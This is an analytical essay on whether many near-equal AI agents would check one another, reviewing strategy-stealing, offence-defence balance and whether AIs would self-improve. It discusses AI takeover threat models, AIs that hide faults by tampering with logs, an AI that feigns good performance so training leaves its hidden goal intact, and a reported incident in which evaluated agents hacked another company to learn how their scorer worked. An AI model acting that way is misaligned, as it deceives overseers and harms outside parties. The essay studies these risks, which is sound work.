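# Self-improvement, cheap offensive weapons and the balance of power among AI agents

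## The balance-of-power argument and what it assumes

The balance-of-power argument is that many agents of similar strength keep one another in check, so that none can dominate or destroy the rest. An agent here is anything that pursues goals and can act on them, such as a government, a company, a terrorist group, or an AI system working without step-by-step instructions. The argument comes from the study of international relations, where the agents are states, but some people now apply it to artificial intelligence. They expect there to be many AI systems of roughly equal ability, with many owners, and think such a world would be fairly safe because any system that attacked would face others as capable as itself.

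The argument is appealing partly because it does not require every AI system to be trustworthy. A few bad systems are tolerable if the rest can restrain them.

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) summarizes the popular dispute as a three-line social-media exchange. One speaker warns that advanced AI can help anyone make a bioweapon, so a single crazy person could destroy the world. Another replies that he can ask his own AI for a vaccine. Yann LeCun then says that his good AI will take down the rogue one.

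Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made a version of the balance-of-power argument in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Asked what would happen if open release of AI models gave attackers more power than defenders, he answered that the systems of the day gave no real help with bioweapons, but that future systems were "a different story". He wanted the technology for those systems spread as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always trail behind: "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." He compared the good systems to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would remove, and LeCun pointed to the number of Americans who own guns. That example gives his argument little support, because police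 have a large advantage over almost any armed citizen, while agents of equal strength have no such advantage over each other.

Yann LeCun made a weaker claim in March 2024 than in January, when his argument required the good side to be ahead. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that bad people are "not going to have superior technology to the good people", which requires only parity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a position between these in a 2024 essay. TIME reported that he expected everyone to have similar models, and governments and large institutions to use their greater computing power to check bad actors. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied that not all large actors are benevolent. In August 2026 Zuckerberg still wanted advanced AI "broadly distributed", according to Fortune (2026).

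LeCun has not become more worried since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test agents. On that account, protection comes from the owner's engineering, not from a balance among AI systems.

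People disagree about AI's uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases what a person or group can do. Introducing a January 2026 interview, Wiblin cites a laboratory troubleshooting test on which AI models scored 45% and leading human virologists 22%. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory work and came away reassured that bioweapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may change this little. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that nobody can build an extinction-level pathogen today, but that enough science would make it possible, taking the ability from zero to nonzero whatever the state of defences. This seems to overlook that a good enough defence would make the pathogen fail. But it does consider attackers who want everybody dead, whom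 the "good AI" reply tends to leave out.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Many agents exist, and none of them controls the others.
2. Their capabilities are similar and stay similar, because each can keep up with its rivals at an acceptable cost. **(Keeping up)**
3. Each agent wants to survive.
4. If one agent attacks, the others can meet the attack. **(Defending)**
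5. So an attack costs the attacker more than it gains, and no agent attacks.

Step 2 concerns near-equal agents, whose capabilities are close enough that none can defeat the others by general superiority alone. The argument could fail at either of the points labeled in bold, even if everything else in it were true. An agent that cannot keep up is no longer part of the balance, and near-equality does not protect an agent if the available weapons let an attacker defeat an equally capable opponent.

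Having more agents, as in step 1, adds potential attackers as well as potential allies against an attacker. If 1,000 agents each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 63%. The argument then works only if step 4 holds nearly every time.

Human safety also does not follow from step 5, because a balance of power can preserve the agents in it and still be bad for everyone else. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the case for many AIs by supposing that each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance that the winner is friendly. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it is on humanity's side, and humans can join coalitions as small states do. They tentatively judge the second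 outcome safer, but add that long wars among AI systems could kill humans as bystanders.

### Balance, offence and defence among states

In international relations, states balance against a dangerous rival by building up their own strength or by forming alliances. Building up strength corresponds to keeping up. Alliances help make step 4 plausible, because the victim doesn't have to stop the attacker alone.

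How well this works depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources an attacker needs to succeed relative to those a defender needs to stop the attack. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, suggests measuring it for states by either the probability that a determined aggressor conquers a target with comparable resources or the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. He counts geography, social structure and alliances, as well as weapons, among the factors that affect the balance.

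Van Evera says that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so by "offense dominant" he means only that offence is easier than usual. But he is writing about taking and holding territory, and an attacker who wants only to destroy does not need to hold anything. For such cases, a stricter definition is useful. A technology is offence-dominant if an attack with it takes far fewer resources than the defence against it.

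Van Evera argues that easy conquest makes war more likely in several ways. It speeds up arms races, makes governments more secretive, and makes agreements harder to verify. It also increases the advantage of striking first. In his example, a surprise attack turns a 2-to-1 disadvantage into a 2-to-1 advantage. If attackers need 3 to 1 to conquer, the surprise achieves little, but if they need only 1.5 to 1, it decides the war. A declining state has a similar reason to attack before its rival grows. The rival faces a commitment problem, because an agent that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

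James Fearon drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if conquest is easy, losing a war is more likely to mean total defeat, so states should be more careful. Van Evera grants that the deduction seems sound but finds very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way. He also thinks that states believe offence is dominant more often than it actually is, and that the belief alone produces the same dangers.

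Tabarrok doubts that new technology shifts the balance much. Computing became cheaper by seven orders of magnitude after the 1970s, yet no country gained a decisive advantage in cyberattack. Deaths in war per head show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. He suggests that this is because every attacker must also defend itself. The computing example gives his view some support. War deaths are weaker evidence because they depend on how long states are willing to go on fighting, whereas Van Evera's measures concern how easily a state can defeat an equal. The historical record also could not include a shift large enough to have ended that record.

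Even agents that want only safety can end up arming against each other. This can happen in a security dilemma, where steps one agent takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

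| | Others can tell the measures apart | Others cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | An agent can protect itself without alarming anyone | Suspicion persists, but modest forces are enough for safety |
| **Offence has the advantage** | Attack is tempting, though preparations for it give a warning | Every precaution looks like a threat, and waiting is dangerous |

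AI capability seems to belong in the right-hand column, because a better model or a larger data centre serves both attack and defence, and a rival cannot easily tell which its owner intends. The row probably depends on the weapon.

Step 4 also covers two kinds of protection, defence and deterrence. Defence makes an attack fail or limits its damage, as a vaccine or a software patch does. Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening to retaliate, even if the attack itself could not be stopped; nuclear-armed states rely on it. Unlike defence, deterrence requires an attacker who cares about surviving. It also requires attribution, which means finding out who carried out the attack, because retaliation needs a target.

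### Why an agent would want to survive and grow stronger

Step 3 does not depend on a survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 public exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the robot being switched off is *p*, the robot gets 1 − *p* on average by ignoring the button and 1 by pressing it, so it presses the button however small *p* is. Survival here is an instrumental goal, one that an agent adopts because it serves some other goal.

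LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would build such a machine without safeguards. His co-author Tony Zador objected that attacking humans invites retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots". In Russell's toy problem, retaliation adds a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so the robot presses only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Believers in a balance of power in effect claim that *c* will always be at least as large as *p*.

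LeCun went further and said that a machine designed only to neutralise a malicious superintelligence would win every time if the two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. If true, this would settle step 4. But a specialised defender has to be designed for particular kinds of attack, and an attacker can choose a kind it was not designed for.

An agent self-improves when it raises its own capability by changing itself, building a stronger successor or acquiring more computing power. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a strong instrumental reason to look for improvements to its own software or hardware, because a good change helps it pursue its goals for the rest of its future.

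The benefit, then, arrives over a long future, and the agent has to be there to collect it. Resources that go into capability now are unavailable for fighting or consumption now. Suppose an agent has 100 units of computing power a year and values each unit it spends on its present purposes, guarding itself included, at 1. It can divert 30 units in the first year to research that raises its supply to 120 in every later year. The research costs 30 once and returns 20 a year. If the agent survives from each year to the next with probability *s*, its expected return is

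20(*s* + *s*² + *s*³ + …) = 20*s*/(1 − *s*),

which exceeds 30 only when *s* is above 0.6. At *s* = 0.9 the agent expects 180 units back for its 30. At *s* = 0.5 it expects 20, and should use the computing power at once.

The research may make survival less likely, since the units diverted to it no longer go to defense. If *s* = 0.9 in ordinary years, an agent that never invests expects 1,000 units over its lifetime. One that invests expects 70 + 1,200*q*, where *q* is its chance of surviving the first year, when its defense is weaker. Investing is better only if *q* is above 0.775, so the agent should put off improving itself if the weaker defense lowers its chance of surviving that year by more than 12.5 percentage points.

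But its rivals face the same choice, and one of them may take the risk and survive. A rival that starts level and grows by a fifth every year, while the cautious agent stands still, is 1.44 times as strong after two years, 1.73 times after three, 2.99 times after six and 3.58 times after seven. By Van Evera's ratios, the cautious agent is exposed by the third year if attackers need an advantage of 1.5 to 1, but not until the seventh if they need 3 to 1. A strong defence therefore gives the cautious agent more time to keep up by whatever means, including strategy-stealing, which is matching a rival by adopting a strategy equivalent to its own.

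### Lag, attack time and defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put both tested steps into one inequality. They imagine an AI system that gets a head start and plans to disempower all rivals for good. Let *AT* be the time it needs to prepare the attack, *DT* the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and *LT* the lag between them. The leader wins outright if

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

Keeping up means a short lag (*LT*), and defending means a short defence time (*DT*). Suppose, for illustration, that the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A single winner is then almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. The defender is always at a disadvantage, because its lag counts against it even when defences take no longer to prepare than attacks.

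The authors prefer a world of many AIs, but they argue provisionally that defence will probably take longer than attack, and that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner. The simple model has no term for retaliation, so it leaves out deterrence, and it assumes that any AI able to improve itself will do so.

We have to rely heavily on equations and analogies to judge whether AI agents would keep up with one another, because nobody has yet watched near-equal, self-improving agents compete for decades. The closest evidence is the race among AI developers. There is a longer record on defence, from nuclear weapons, software attacks, biological weapons programmes and pandemics, and real programmes have failed or succeeded for reasons that a three-variable model would leave out. But humans ran nearly all of those programmes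 and were the ones at risk. Pathogens do not infect software, so an AI agent might have far less to defend than the people around it, and we can assess that difference only by argument.

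## Matching a rival by copying it or by using AI tools

An agent that is falling behind can try to copy its rival. When people's rival is an advanced AI system, the closest copy would be another AI system that takes over their decisions, which is a problem for them. Two arguments suggest that people can keep up without giving up those decisions. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that a group of people with the same resources as an AI system can usually find a strategy about as good as the AI's. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people have little need for the AI's long-range strategies, because AI tools that do short tasks whose results people can check would give them most of its advantages.

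### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

Christiano imagines that an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the people split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all hundred parties end up with equal influence over the long-run future. The AI gets 1% of that influence and people get the rest.

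The argument depends on each group being as effective as the AI, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a counterpart that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing proof shows that the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it. The assumption does not require anyone to spy on the rival or imitate its moves. Making money is the easy case, since an aligned AI (one that does what its owners want) can follow the same plan as the unaligned AI and pay the proceeds to its owners.

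The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which considers a game with *n* players and some unknown fact *X* about the world. Each player *i* submits one action *aᵢ* and then receives a non-negative share *sᵢ*(*X*, *a*₁, …, *aₙ*). The shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, they swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. Her main theorem is that a coalition that has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the other side's policy can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares, whatever *X* is.

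The proof divides the majority into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and lets any leftover players do anything. Each group draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the opposing coalition uses. By symmetry, the coalition and the *k* − 1 groups all expect the same share. These *k* shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the coalition expects at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* = 100 gives Christiano's case.

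The leftover players can put the majority at a disadvantage. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar into a pot, which the others divide. Two allies choose one colour each. If the other three all choose blue, the ally on red collects four dollars and the ally on blue pays one, so together they gain three dollars. If the three split two against one, the allies still gain 50 cents. The three therefore lose whatever they choose, even though they are a majority and the game is symmetric. If we convert the payoffs into shares of 1, three-fifths of the players get only half. Against a rival with 1%, almost nobody is left over, but among a handful of near-equal agents the leftover players could matter a good deal.

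Taylor also proved that a minority has no such protection. In her example, players earn only by naming the same number as most of the others, so a majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything. This is a problem for the balance-of-power argument, because in a world of a hundred near-equal agents, each agent is a minority. Each can expect a hundredth of the total if the others act separately, but 51 acting together could leave the other 49 with almost nothing.

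The game also leaves out most of what makes a conflict dangerous. The shares always add up to 1, so no action can destroy anything. All players move at once, so nobody can strike first. The players are interchangeable, so none is easier to kill than another. Taylor worried instead that the best way to gain resources in the real world depends on where an agent is and what it already has. A copied strategy would therefore have to be something like a method for making a plan from the copier's own circumstances, and she did not know how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

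### Copying a rival that improves itself

Groups with a large share of resources still need to copy a rival's strategies if the rival is growing. Suppose the AI with 1% increases its capability by 20% every year while the 99 groups stand still. It overtakes all of them together in the 26th year, or in the seventh if it doubles every year. The strategies that people need to match therefore include self-improvement, which for an AI may mean building a stronger successor.

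People can do the same only if they can build a stronger AI that stays on their side. Christiano lists failure to do this first among eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers it the most important. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who want paperclips. The unaligned AI might have similar trouble controlling its own successor, which would slow it down too, but people cannot count on that.

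So the argument shows that people can keep up with a self-improving rival if they solve the alignment problem and nothing else gives the rival an edge. Christiano found this useful because it means alignment researchers only have to produce AI that can compete for flexible influence on its owners' behalf, and don't first have to work out what people ultimately value.

### Where copying fails in a conflict

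Four of the other failures Christiano lists concern conflict, and one of these is human fragility. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and people could not make the same threat back. They could threaten power stations and chip factories, and Christiano allows that the machines' reliance on complex infrastructure might be the greater weakness. But an AI that serves people also has to protect them, because it needs them alive to find out what they want. He mentions storing people and reviving them later as an extreme remedy, which he thinks would work but almost certainly will not be necessary.

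Threats can also shift the outcome even when both sides are equally fragile. Christiano supposes that 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% another, and that the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the world is worth 100 units, the majority keeps 50 by giving in. If it refuses, it keeps 99 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the minority carries out the threat. Giving in is better once *p* is above 49/99, or about 49.5%. The majority cannot copy this tactic, because it would have to risk 99 units to win 1, and few would believe its threat. It could adopt a policy of refusing all threats to avoid inviting more, but that works only if the minority expects the refusal and cares about its own single unit. Christiano had no strong view of how serious this problem is but could imagine it being a big one.

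Recklessness is a related advantage. An agent that does not care whether the world survives can use productive but risky methods that a careful agent has to avoid. Christiano was not very worried about this, because he thought it much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Few people are trying to kill everyone, but he did not think they were rare enough to make accidents the larger danger. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI and decision theory, pointed out that some people do want everyone dead and could build AI systems to kill them. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage and that it might deserve its own entry on the list.

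The last of the four is about saving. If the AI spends everything it has on influencing the long run and people spend a tenth, Christiano would not be surprised if the AI's 1% became about 10%. The exact figure is 9.2%, since the AI spends 1 unit and people spend 9.9. He thinks this is a one-time gain that doesn't affect the rest of the argument, and suggests that a majority might take some of it back, for example by taxing savers. It also seems the least troubling of the four, because people can see it coming and save more in response. They may not be able to respond to the plague, because it may kill everyone, and a successful threat to destroy the world can take half of everything from them at once.

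Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can assume it and then study the exceptions. A later reviewer of his post on the forum LessWrong thought the same list showed the assumption to be mostly false. Christiano added that a large majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad, without copying it. This is probably the better argument for his 99% case, but it relies on superior strength, so it doesn't apply to agents of nearly equal strength.

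### Strategies that people cannot understand

Wei Dai's main objection was that people may be unable to observe or understand an AI's long-term strategy. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human can see that his opponent is getting better positions, but can respond only by handing every decision to his own program that plays directly to win.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI doesn't need to see the rival's strategy, because it can use whatever procedure the rival used to find it. Dai doubted this too, because the unaligned AI finds its strategy by planning towards a definite long-term goal. An AI that mostly carries out its users' more immediate wishes has no such goal, so it cannot use the same procedure. Christiano answered that good plans for a long-term goal usually translate into plans for gaining flexible influence, and that even an AI that understood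 nothing about its user could look for a strategy useful for many long-term goals. He acknowledged that he was explaining the assumption, not proving it.

Dai seems right that there is a tension. An AI that waits for its users to understand each step will lose to one that doesn't, but an AI that doesn't wait can gain power on their behalf in ways they cannot check. In his reply, Christiano accepts an AI that doesn't wait and relies on alignment to make it safe. People would then keep up with the rival by having an AI that plans much as the rival does.

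### The firm with a human chief executive

Barak and Edelman think there may be few superhuman long-term strategies to worry about. They divide goals by how soon somebody can judge the result. Designing a bridge or writing software is a short-term goal, because others can test the product on its own merits. Running a country or a company is a long-term goal, because nobody can say with confidence whether the strategy was good until it has played out, perhaps over years. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that only such systems will be powerful in several key fields. If short-term AI tools were powerful in those fields too, people using them would not be at a severe disadvantage.

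Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The human's AI adviser can propose selling a product at a loss and explain that this would raise market share. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies that can't be explained in this way. They compare such strategies to a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only because of an enormous tree of later moves and replies. The owners would have to follow the strategy blindly, and would see no benefit if they stopped halfway.

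They expect such strategies to be of little use outside games, because the world is too unpredictable. Elaborate weather models beat simple averages over days or weeks, but not at longer range, because small errors grow until more computing can't help. If business and politics are similar, superior reasoning helps an AI a lot in engineering but little in setting strategy. As evidence they cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2 above. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

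The Swedish scores are weak evidence. In comments on the essay, Christiano pointed out that intelligence could matter a great deal in a chief executive's job even if chief executives are not extremely intelligent, because boards also select for experience and other abilities, and select imperfectly. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if cleverer executives did better, good short-term AI might give ordinary ones the same benefit.

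Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disputed the argument from chaos. She said the standard results about unpredictability concern systems that stay within a bounded range, where the starting point eventually stops mattering. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries and are nowhere near their limits, so an agent can plan to have more of both without predicting the details. Barak replied that one can separate the long-run future into a predictable part, which simple rules capture best, and a chaotic part that is noise. Kosoy answered that processes on different timescales affect each other, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

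Both could be right. People can follow a simple rule like gathering resources as well as any AI can, so Barak's claim holds for the choice of strategy. But the side that gathers resources faster still wins, and its speed depends on engineering, research and persuasion. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strong in the first two. The human-led firm therefore keeps up only if its AI tools are as good as the other firm's and its executive does not slow them down.

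Kosoy doubted that the tools would be as good, because people have to tell them what to do. Somebody has to define even a seemingly short-term job such as "prevent hacking". Barak thought this was a poor example, because people already catalogue and score software vulnerabilities, and anybody can check an exploit by running it. Kosoy partly agreed, but said that fully specifying a realistic program would take enormous effort, and that an attacker could still exploit a hardware flaw the specification doesn't cover.

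Kosoy also thought that AI systems might trust each other more readily than people do and exchange information much faster, which would give the all-AI firm an advantage even if its rival had identical tools. Barak replied that one should compare whole organisations, in which AI tools already supply the memory and speed that people lack. He also expected people to be reluctant to trust an AI as a leader unless it were far better. Kosoy answered that the AI could pose as a human or hire one as a front.

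### How far scaling laws limit self-improvement

Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI cannot improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its own code. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance depends on the data and computing power that go into it. If a given amount of computing power allows only a certain level of performance, an AI has to buy or seize more hardware to get much better, which is slow and visible to rivals.

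In a simple scaling law, a model's error falls as *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is computing power and *a* and *b* are constants. Edelman observed that better designs seem to change the exponent *b* very little, so a competitor can make up for a worse design by multiplying *C* by some constant. Christiano accepted this but argued that better research can also make up for having less computing power, because it lowers the amount needed for the same result. He conservatively guessed that doubling research effort cuts that amount to a quarter. On that guess, efficiency grows with the square of research effort, so an AI with 1% of the hardware would match people with 99% if it did about ten times as much research, since 10² is roughly 99.

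It can also compound. If AI systems do the research, a fourfold saving lets the same hardware run four times as many of them, which is two more doublings of research effort and brings a further sixteenfold saving. Christiano thought such numbers could easily produce explosive growth until returns diminished, though he agreed with Barak and Edelman that unlimited rapid improvement is unrealistic. But a limit helps the other agents only if the leader reaches it before getting too far ahead, and the scaling laws don't show where that limit is.

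With 99 times the hardware, people could respond by running 99 times as many AI researchers, if they are willing to let AI systems do that work and can trust the results.

### Do the tools stay short-term?

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions. His main disagreement was about whether developers who want only short-term tools would get them. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how things look an hour after release. This favours software that works, but also software that hides its faults, for example by altering logs or faking user reports. If the company discovers the tampering weeks later and trains against it, the AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways the company will never notice. In the second case, it has a long-term goal that nobody intended. Christiano's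 "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the methods of 2022.

Christiano gave a 25% chance to a second possibility, in which an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. The AI then has a reason to perform well, because good performance keeps training from changing the goal, and its behaviour looks just like that of an honest tool. Edelman answered that this would have to happen extremely consistently to support the claim that only long-term systems are powerful. That is a fair reply to the claim, but Christiano was concerned that developers might be unable to tell the bad systems from the good ones, even if the bad ones were uncommon.

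A reader asked at the time whether Barak and Edelman were predicting that AI systems in, say, 2026 could not work mostly alone for long periods, and offered a bet. Barak predicted that any system that could would consist of parts that each make progress people can understand. For example, a self-driving car could travel from New York to Los Angeles by completing many short legs, and nobody would train it by rewarding it only on arrival.

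The jobs have since become much longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks do not give reliable estimates beyond that. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

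By Barak and Edelman's definition these are still short-term jobs, since they had years in mind. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, which is close to the firm with the human chief executive. But one of Barak and Edelman's reasons for expecting the jobs to stay short is now weaker. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings, because the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps before a reward. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps and about 0.004% survive 1,000. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks. The calculation assumes that feedback comes only at the end, but much real work gives some along the way.

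The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raises a different difficulty. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR's investigation found that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Even this very short-term goal led to a break-in at another company. Barak and Edelman had granted that short-term systems carry risks of their own, but their argument for parity depends on people being able to rely on such systems in a contest with a hostile AI. Christiano had warned that AI systems people use for defence might join the other side if alignment problems were widespread.

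### When defence costs more than attack

If attack and defence take equal resources, either way of matching a rival is enough for people to defend themselves. An attacker with 1 unit of resources cannot beat a group that also has 1 unit and equally good tools, and 99 such groups could easily defend one another.

Now suppose the defence takes *r* times as many resources as the attack. If a single defence protects everyone once it is built, the 99 groups can pool their resources and defend themselves until *r* reaches 99. If each group has to build its own protection, because the attacker can choose whom to hit, they need 99*r* units in total but have only 99, so they fail as soon as *r* is above 1. Real defences lie in between, since the design of a patch or vaccine is shared but each computer or person still has to receive it.

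Neither argument is a reason to think *r* is small. Barak came closest to giving one in his exchange with Kosoy, where he predicted that attackers and defenders would keep looking for the same software vulnerabilities, both using AI, and that this would not necessarily shift the balance. That may be right, but he offered it as a belief about software. One reader of the essay also noted that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning can choose short plans, and breaking into computer networks is a short plan.

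Copying the attack doesn't help much either. Another reader compared strategy-stealing to a duel between two equally fast cowboys, in which one waits to see the other draw before copying him and is too late. Strictly, this misses Christiano's point, because the second cowboy could also have planned from the start to shoot first. But if both plan to shoot first, their chances are equal, as the symmetry argument implies, and one or both will probably die.

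Christiano's alternative to copying is to stop a hostile minority by force, which requires the majority to know about the threat in time. A group with 1% of resources and a way to kill the rest has a strong reason to hide. Barak later put more weight on this problem in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he claims that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, though he says he left out hedges and caveats for readability. One reader on LessWrong replied that the case for survival was "missing a lot". Detection is most useful against attacks that do their damage slowly, and an AI that knew it was being watched would prefer a fast one.

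The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks the emphasis on rogue AI is a mistake. He sees the fundamental danger as the power that artificial superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Barak and Edelman treated harm by people who misuse AI as real but outside their subject. If Nielsen is right, that harm is hard to set aside, because if 99 groups have matched the AI in every capability, each of them could also make the weapon.

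Christiano thought cybersecurity was unusual because defenders might plausibly win even against a much more capable attacker, though he did not think this was true yet in 2022. He feared that other targets would be harder to protect. Kosoy gave Barak the example of biological security measures. She did not see how anyone would verify that they are foolproof, whereas a programmer can sometimes prove that software meets its specification.

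## Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Keeping up with an AI would be much easier if it did not want to get stronger. Most writers on AI risk assume that it would, for the reason Omohundro gave, which is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, takes the same view. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because a stronger successor threatens the original AI in the same way that strong AI threatens humans. Salib wrote the first version in May 2023, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released a later one in May 2024.

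If he is right, near-equal AIs could stay near-equal with almost no effort, since none of them would try to pull ahead. He has to show that an AI has reason to fear a stronger successor, that AIs able to build one would probably see the danger, and that they could avoid an arms race among themselves. He uses words like "fear" metaphorically, meaning only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.

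### A stronger successor as a rival

Salib borrows his premises from the usual case for fearing powerful AI: a very capable system can have any goal, it has reasons to protect itself and gather resources whatever that goal is, and nobody knows how to ensure that a new system has the goals its makers intended. These premises also apply when the maker is an AI. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it, and the steel AI soon starts taking apart the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on.

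An AI can still come into conflict with its successor if it gives the successor the same goal. Suppose the original earns reward only for paperclips it makes itself. If it copies that rule into its successor, the successor earns reward only for the ones it makes, and the two compete for steel.

The original AI could instead train its successor on the same score it was trained on. But a system can learn a goal that differs from the score its trainers use, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were worthless. Similarly, an AI whose trainers rewarded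 it for making paperclips may actually care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same score, may discover that casting is faster and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would regard it as a failure. It would be no safer for the original to retrain itself, because the AI it becomes may have new goals and no wish to change back.

This argument is much weaker for improvements that involve no new training. An AI that moves to faster processors, or rents more of them, keeps the same learned parameters and so presumably the same goals. Salib replies that better hardware might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that a mind running at enormous speed could behave differently, as a human brain simulated at that speed probably would. The first reply is about whether humans would notice, not whether the AI would be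 afraid to try. The second seems plausible for enormous speeds but not for a modest speedup.

Salib also thinks making copies is risky, because copies with self-centred goals would compete with each other. But an AI could give each copy a short task and delete it afterwards, which leaves little time for a conflict to develop. Together, these safer improvements could be large. Buying or seizing hardware is slow and visible, though, as Barak and Edelman pointed out, so an AI that feared retraining but not adding hardware would be growing in the way that humans and rival AIs can most easily see and match.

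### Gans's earlier model

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. He imagines an economy in which anyone can take everything that a less powerful agent owns. A paperclip AI starts with no power but can spend resources to get some. As an illustration, suppose people own 100 units, spread evenly along a scale of power from 0 to 1, and that reaching power *s* costs 30*s*² units. The AI's net gain is then

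100*s* − 30*s*²,

which keeps rising all the way to *s* = 1. The AI takes everything and has 70 units left for paperclips.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and can gain power only by switching on one that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on and would keep whatever it took, so no more paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take anything from it.

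Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could design the specialist to hand over what it takes and then stop, because a specialist that thinks it might be needed again has a reason to keep running and gathering power. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly and keep its goals. If it could, the result would again be the one with 70 units.

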